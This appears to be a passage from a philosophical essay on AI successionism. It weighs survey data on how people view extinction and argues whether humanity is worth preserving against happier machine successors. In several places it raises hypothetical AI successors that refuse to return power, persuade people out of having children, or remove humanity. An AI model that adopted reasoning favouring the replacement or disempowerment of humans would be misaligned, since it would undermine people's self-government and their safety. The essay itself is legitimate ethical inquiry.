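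The other conditions each changed one part of the story. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder to think about the long-term consequences. In the fourth, the utopia condition, they read that humanity would have a very long, wonderfully happy future if it survived. Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also ran the control and utopia conditions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people whose top priority was reducing existential risk. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

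| Condition | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most members of the public gave more weight to the immediate deaths than to the lost future. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad doubled. The American share rose by only ten percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues think people neglect the future partly because they feel so strongly for the victims.

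Sterilisation is the closest of these cases to a peaceful succession, but the catastrophe forces infertility on people, which seriously harms anyone who wants children. A participant might therefore think the first 80% of sterilisations matter most and still find it dreadful if everyone became sterile. Nobody told participants that successors would follow, either. The happy future in the utopia condition belonged to human beings, so we can't tell whether a happy future for machines would have mattered as much to participants.

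*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer surveys in which between 66% and 70% of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad. Between 6% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. Participants judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered a painless one bad. This seems to favour further-loss views, though a painless extinction can still cut lives short. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

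### From private choices to a collective one

Humanity could die out without anyone choosing it. Suppose every couple had exactly one child. Each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and after 18 generations, or roughly 540 years, eight billion people would have become about 30,000. Torres notes that a population may need as few as 150 people or as many as 40,000 to keep enough genetic diversity to survive. If the higher figure is right, 30,000 people would be too few for humanity to survive.

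People can choose not to have children without wanting humanity to die out. Everyone in a society might want humanity to continue but hope that other people will have the children. Their free choices would together produce a result that none of them wanted. On Finneron-Burns's account, they might not have wronged one another. But advocates of succession could not cite the low birth rate as evidence that humanity had agreed to be replaced.

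Some choices are also less free than they look. If successors bid up the price of land until young couples can't afford a home, fewer babies will be born without anyone forcing them. Persuasion can be troubling too. If Torres's persuasive machine used good arguments and no coercion to talk everyone out of having children, an equivalence theorist would presumably accept the result. But people who couldn't tell its good arguments from its tricks couldn't know which had convinced them.

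### Dissenters and the last generation

Shiller would leave dissenters free to have children, and very few of them could be enough to keep humanity going. If only one person in 200,000 wanted children, that would be 40,000 people out of eight billion, enough even on the highest estimate of how many people are needed, if they could find one another.

It might not be enough to leave the dissenters alone. A tiny population would need land, hospitals and perhaps stored eggs and sperm to make up for its lack of genetic diversity. If successors controlled nearly everything, the dissenters would depend on them for these. A civilisation as wealthy as the one Shulman and Bostrom imagine could provide them at trivial cost, so refusing would be hard to justify.

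Even people who had agreed to the decline might find its last years unbearable. Masny's *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (2025) lists despair from knowing "it all ends with us" among the possible reasons to prevent extinction. Torres observes that in ordinary disasters, people comfort each other by saying it isn't the end of the world. The last generation couldn't say that, though it might take some comfort in good successors. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) follows a pandemic survivor crushed by loneliness.

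Benatar thinks the final generation's lives might be so miserable that creating some new people to make the end easier would be justified, a plan he calls *phased extinction*. The new people would face the same problem, but each generation could be smaller than the last, so fewer people would have to live through the end.

Because of the non-identity problem, the last people probably couldn't complain that earlier generations had made them worse off by having so few children. But they would have claims on anyone alive at the same time, including the successors. They would need company and care in old age, and they should be free to have children if they changed their minds.

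### Who could decide for everyone?

A peaceful succession also requires somebody to build the successors and give them power. Each person has the authority to decide whether to have children, but nobody has the same authority over a handover that would change life for everyone. People who choose not to have children have not agreed to let machines run their country. Häggström wants the support of a solid majority before anyone launches a superintelligence, and that seems the least we should ask for before a handover, even a safe one.

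Even if a majority voted to let humanity die out, few people would think it was entitled to forbid the minority to have children. The majority also couldn't commit the next generation to dying out, since its members might want families of their own.

A handover of power would be harder to reverse than a low birth rate. People who regretted having so few children could have more, at least while enough of them were young, but the successors might refuse to return power to people who regretted giving it up. Children born afterwards would live under rulers they had never accepted. Whoever arranged the handover would therefore owe those children a way to undo it, even if everyone alive at the time had voted for it.

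## Is humanity worth keeping for its own sake?

Suppose everyone freely agrees to the handover, nobody ever wants to undo it, nobody dies early or has any complaint, and the successors' lives go much better than ours would have gone. Many people would still be sorry that humanity had ended, and further-loss theorists think this could be reasonable. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May suggests that our extinction might make the world better, because animals would suffer less, and still be a tragedy. Even if the loss is real, though, it may not be a good enough reason to prevent the handover.

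People who want to keep humanity might appeal to the value of what already exists, to their own attachments and projects, to the value of humanity in itself, or to loyalty to their own side. The choice matters because successors who inherited our culture might satisfy some of these reasons but not others.

### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Cohen thinks a curator who happily destroyed a fine statue to make a slightly better one would be treating the old statue as a mere container of beauty. This extends the complaint about treating people as containers of happiness to art and institutions. Cohen also thinks people can value something because of its special relation to them, and that we must accept some things as given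 rather than try to reshape everything.

If humanity is valuable in this way, replacing it with somewhat better successors would be a similar mistake. Successors who inherited our culture would only partly satisfy Cohen. They might keep particular songs, languages and universities going, but they would not be the particular species that made them.

Unlike a statue, which will last if people leave it alone, humanity lasts only if people keep having children. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, also points out that we don't always have reason to make valuable things last. Nobody needs to preserve a beautiful chalk drawing on a pavement for ever. Species normally die out or change into others, so someone might say that humanity is more like the drawing than the statue.

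Nebel's most awkward case for Cohen is All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen liked to use as an example. Suppose it becomes a Christian rock record label that hosts children's parties. If the new All Souls has some value of its own, Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep it as it is and no reason to restore the old college. The principle likewise protects humanity only because humanity exists now. If machines had replaced humanity and could bring it back from frozen embryos by giving up part of their own civilisation, the principle would favour keeping that civilisation intact.

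Nebel prefers a different principle, on which we have reason to preserve something if it is worth caring about for its own sake and would benefit from lasting longer. A friendship may benefit from continuing, but a chalk drawing may gain nothing from lasting for ever. A possible replacement has no competing claim, because coming into existence cannot be better for it than never existing. If humanity can fare well or badly, as Nebel thinks ecosystems can, a peaceful extinction might be bad for humanity without being bad for any human being. This resembles the narrow person-affecting view, with humanity in place of a person. But things can also go well for the Nazi Party, as Nebel notes, and nobody should care about that for the party's sake. So we would still need to explain why humanity, apart from the people in it, deserves our concern.

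Consequentialists might not need a special principle. According to *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), they can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. A successor species would not be the one that invented writing, just as a new statue would not have stood in the square during the revolution. But consequentialists would have to weigh this value against everything good in the successors' lives.

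It is hard to say how Cohen would settle that competition. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, reports that Cohen declined to say how much weight his principle should have against others, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes his bias as non-absolute. The replacement in the statue case is only somewhat better, whereas enthusiasts for succession promise an enormous improvement.

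### Who would carry on our projects?

*Why Worry About Future Generations?* (Scheffler 2018) starts from what people already care about. Greaves's review of the book lists four kinds of reason Scheffler gives for caring about future generations: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. His story of worldwide infertility, in which people's activities lose much of their value, illustrates our interest in there being future people. We also love humanity and want the things we value to last. The reciprocity is that future people depend on us for their existence, while we depend on them to give our work a point.

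Scheffler thinks that, in one sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he says that the imminent disappearance of the human race would do more than our own deaths to stop other things from mattering to us.

Successors could take the place of future people in some projects but not others. A composer might be content with an audience of conscious machines, but a cancer researcher needs future patients who can get cancer. In a passage quoted by Crocker (2021), Scheffler defines humanity's survival more strictly, as requiring that human beings continue to be "causally related in familiar ways" to those before and after them. Machines we designed would be causally related to us, but they wouldn't be human, and we wouldn't have created them in a familiar way.

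Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, agrees that we can reasonably care a great deal about humanity's future, but thinks this is because we are attached to humanity, not because we contribute to it. Grateful machines would be enough for people who only want their work to benefit someone, but they may not satisfy someone who is attached to humanity, just as a grandmother would not be satisfied if a polite stranger inherited her house.

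Wallace argues that we love humanity as a species with a history, which has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings, and not only as a biological species. Successors who knew our history and continued our traditions would preserve much of this. But Wallace also observes that nearly all meaningful human activities depend on our biological limits. A marathon is an achievement because human legs get tired, and a robot that could run for a year without stopping would not really be carrying on the sport. Even successors who cared about everything we care about might be unable to do some of it.

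Reasons based on attachment also last only as long as the attachment does. On Scheffler's account, as Nebel explains it, valuing something requires being acquainted with it, so we cannot yet value successors as we value humanity. But people who grew up with kind machines could become attached to them. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) defends a bias towards existing things partly by arguing that severing an attachment is painful. If humanity dwindled over several centuries, the last people might feel little of this pain. Nebel objects that we have reason to protect even a wilderness that nobody has ever visited or valued. Anyone who thinks humanity would be worth saving even if the last humans didn't care about it needs a reason that doesn't depend on those humans' feelings.

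### Does humanity have final value?

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we have a reason to keep humanity going because it has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. He compares it to great works of art, cultures and the wonders of nature. Suppose trillions of happy people could either all live at once, after which humanity would end, or live one generation after another over a very long time. If their lives were equally good in both futures, the total view would rank the two equally. Frick thinks we have a reason to prefer the longer history, because cherishing something means wanting it to last rather than wanting as much of it as possible.

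Finneron-Burns objects that humanity lasts only if there are more humans, so Frick cannot avoid wanting more of them. But her own comparison with a forest suggests an answer, since someone who wants a forest to survive must replace the trees that die but doesn't have to cover the whole country with trees.

Frick has a harder time explaining why only human beings could have this value. He mentions our capacity for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, and our art, science and sense of history, but successors could have all of these too. They could also be sentient, conscious and rational, the traits on which Lavazza and Vilaça base their claim that humans have absolute intrinsic value.

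Machines might even preserve what is valuable about humanity better than some humans would. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but she thinks humanity would not. Frick imagines generations of humans who each start from scratch, knowing nothing about earlier ones, and he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Machines that read Homer and thought of themselves as our heirs would seem to have kept more of it. But according to Wallace, Frick also counts the relationships between parents and children as part of humanity, and machines built in a factory might not have those.

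### Fanciullo's objection

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against counting humanity's final value, or any similar value, in addition to the welfare of future people. Extinction is better than a future in which every life is miserable, so humanity's final value cannot outweigh unlimited misery. He assumes that extinction is also better than a future in which every life is just barely not worth living, but worse than one in which every life is just barely worth living. If the lives in the better of these two futures were made bad one at a time, humanity's survival would at some point stop being better than extinction, and defenders of final value have to say where that point is.

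If only welfare counts, the question is easy to answer. Suppose there will be a trillion lives, each with a welfare of either 1 or −1. If half are good and half are bad, the total is zero, and survival is exactly as good as extinction. If one of the good lives were bad instead, the total would be −2, and extinction would be better.

Defenders of final value could say that humanity's final value disappears as soon as total welfare is negative. But then, Fanciullo argues, final value makes a difference only when the total is exactly zero, so it matters no more than whether one person's life is slightly good or slightly bad. They could instead say that humanity is still worth keeping when total welfare is −2. If its final value is 100 million units, survival remains better than extinction until another 50 million lives have turned bad. Fanciullo thinks any reason for setting the threshold at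 50 million, rather than 49 million or 51 million, would be arbitrary.

They might also say that slightly bad futures and extinction are only *imprecisely* equal. Similarly, perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but one more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. Fanciullo replies that survival must still become definitely worse than extinction somewhere along the series, and it seems just as arbitrary to say where.

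He admits that this doesn't refute the belief in final value, since there could be a correct answer that nobody knows. Most people who value more than one thing are in this position. A father may be unable to say how much extra pay would justify missing his daughter's birthday without having to conclude that the birthday has no value.

Fanciullo's first objection is also much weaker once we consider successors. He has in mind an extinction that leaves nobody behind, not even posthumans. Suppose instead that a human future would contain 90 units of welfare and a successors' future would contain 100. If humanity's final value is 20, the human future is better by 110 to 100, even if humanity would have had no final value had human lives been bad overall. So final value can matter a great deal without making a miserable future worth having. But the problem of arbitrariness is then more pressing,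 because the successors' future is better if humanity's final value is only 5.

### Whose side are you on?

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defends special concern for human beings without claiming that humanity matters to the universe. He thinks philosophers who call this concern a prejudice are projecting human attitudes onto the universe. There is no cosmic ranking of who matters most, and human beings don't need one to care especially about one another.

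Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Even if they are right, he thinks one question remains for us: "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) puts his question in a story about aliens who attack the Earth, but self-defence would be reason enough to resist those aliens. His benevolent aliens are a better comparison with worthy successors, who might also be right about what would be best.

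Knowing our poems would not put these aliens on our side, and inheriting our culture might not put our successors on our side either. But Williams's question has less force if nobody is trying to remove us. People who choose artificial heirs are not obviously betraying anyone, so Williams gives us a better reason to resist replacement than to object to a peaceful decline.

Racists can also ask which side you are on, as Williams does. Savulescu and Singer have both criticised Williams, and *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends him against them. Savulescu complains that Williams underestimates how much speciesism, or bias in favour of one's own species, resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. He also thinks Williams relies on internalism about reasons, the disputed view that what we have reason to do depends on what we already care about. If internalism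 is true, someone who feels no loyalty to humanity may have no reason to defend it.

The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* add that critics of speciesism can judge from an ordinary human point of view, without speaking for the universe, that humans are no more important than other animals.

Williams answered the charge that favouring humans is like racism by pointing out that racists usually defend their preferences with claims about intelligence or character, which turn out to be rationalisations. Someone who rescues a stranger because "it's a human being" doesn't seem to need any further claim. This difference is real, but it can't be the whole answer, because someone who preferred white people without making any claims about their abilities would still be a racist.

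Someone who hopes that fewer babies of another race will be born is a racist, even though those babies don't exist. This weakens the argument that favoring humanity differs from racism because racism harms people who exist, whereas nobody suffers if we never build successors.

Wallace's point about human limits suggests a better reply. Skin colour makes little difference to how someone lives, apart from how other people treat them, whereas having a human body affects nearly everything, including childhood, hunger, sex and old age. Wanting this way of life to continue is therefore more like wanting a language to survive than a skin colour. But the reply works only if the successors would live very differently. It would be much harder to object to android children who grew up, fell in love and aged as we do.

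### Smarter and kinder relatives

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, opposes AI successionism because she prefers her own kind. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that counts only biological humans. But she also prefers her relatives to other people with similar traits, and would not want them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

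Her comparison is powerful partly because killing or sterilising people is wrong even if they are strangers. Suppose instead that nobody in a family wants children, and a nicer family will eventually move into their house. The older relatives may be sad, and nobody should tell them that the newcomers' better lives make their sadness irrational. But few people would think anyone had a duty to keep the family going.

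Panickssery would accept a very gradual change in which each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She compares this to our evolution from chimps. She also imagines chimps that raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Better creatures replace the chimps in both stories, but the chimps have descendants only in the first. On this view, posthumans descended from us might be acceptable, but machines would be like the llamas even if they inherited our culture.

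She says that evolution has hardwired this preference into her. One reader replied that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt their opponents, which they are right to resist. But evolution also explains why parents love their children, so the origin of a preference doesn't show whether we should act on it.

A mother may save her own daughter before a stranger's child. This doesn't mean that her daughter matters more, since the stranger may also put his own child first. Similarly, human beings may be allowed to favour humanity even if successors would matter just as much. The claim that humans matter *more* is much stronger, because it means that even an impartial judge, or a successor, ought to favour us. Panickssery doesn't need this claim, and Williams's argument doesn't support it, because Williams denies that we can rank humans from the point of view of the universe.

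A permission to favour one's own kind has limits. A father may spend money on his son's education that would do more good elsewhere, but he may not steal that money from other children. The permission also extends to people with different attachments. If Panickssery may put humanity first because she loves it, then presumably an engineer who thinks of his machines as his children may favour them, and the machines may favour each other. Partiality can explain why we don't have to step aside for happier beings, but it can't resolve a conflict in which both sides want the same land.

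### Survival, control or a ban

Some ways of keeping humanity alive would not satisfy any of these views. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. She thinks humanity would already be over. The "token number" of humans that Shiller would allow for the sake of diversity might be enough if it meant something like the population of Iceland, where under half a million people support their own literature and universities. Final value may not require many more people, since Frick sees no reason to make humanity as numerous as possible. Cohen's and Scheffler's reasons require more, because they concern the many particular things that people value. Someone who has devoted her life to Bengali poetry wants people to keep reading it in Bengali, which a population the size of Iceland's probably wouldn't do.

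If the successors' civilisation spanned many stars, they would give up almost nothing by leaving people the Earth, so even a fairly small final value might justify it. That value would need to be much larger if humans and successors had to share a single crowded planet.

Human control of the whole future is harder to defend. Parliaments and self-governing towns are valuable and already exist, so Cohen's principle supports keeping them. It doesn't support extending human control to other galaxies, where no human institutions exist yet. Scheffler wants future people to flourish, which probably requires them to run their own communities but not everyone else's. Williams gives the strongest reason for humans to keep some power, which is that people who depend entirely on benevolent successors could do nothing if the successors decided that the world would be better without them. This justifies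 humans having enough power to protect themselves, but it doesn't justify ruling over successors who would have their own claim to self-government.

None of these arguments supports a ban on making successors who would live alongside us. Their arrival would not destroy anything Cohen wanted to keep or break Scheffler's chain of human generations. If Torres is right that coexistence would soon turn into replacement, a ban might be justified as a precaution, but that depends on a forecast about how successors would behave. A long delay would be easier to justify than a permanent ban. Successors we didn't build this century could still be built in the next, whereas if humanity died out, even a perfect re-creation from frozen embryos would not continue the same human history.
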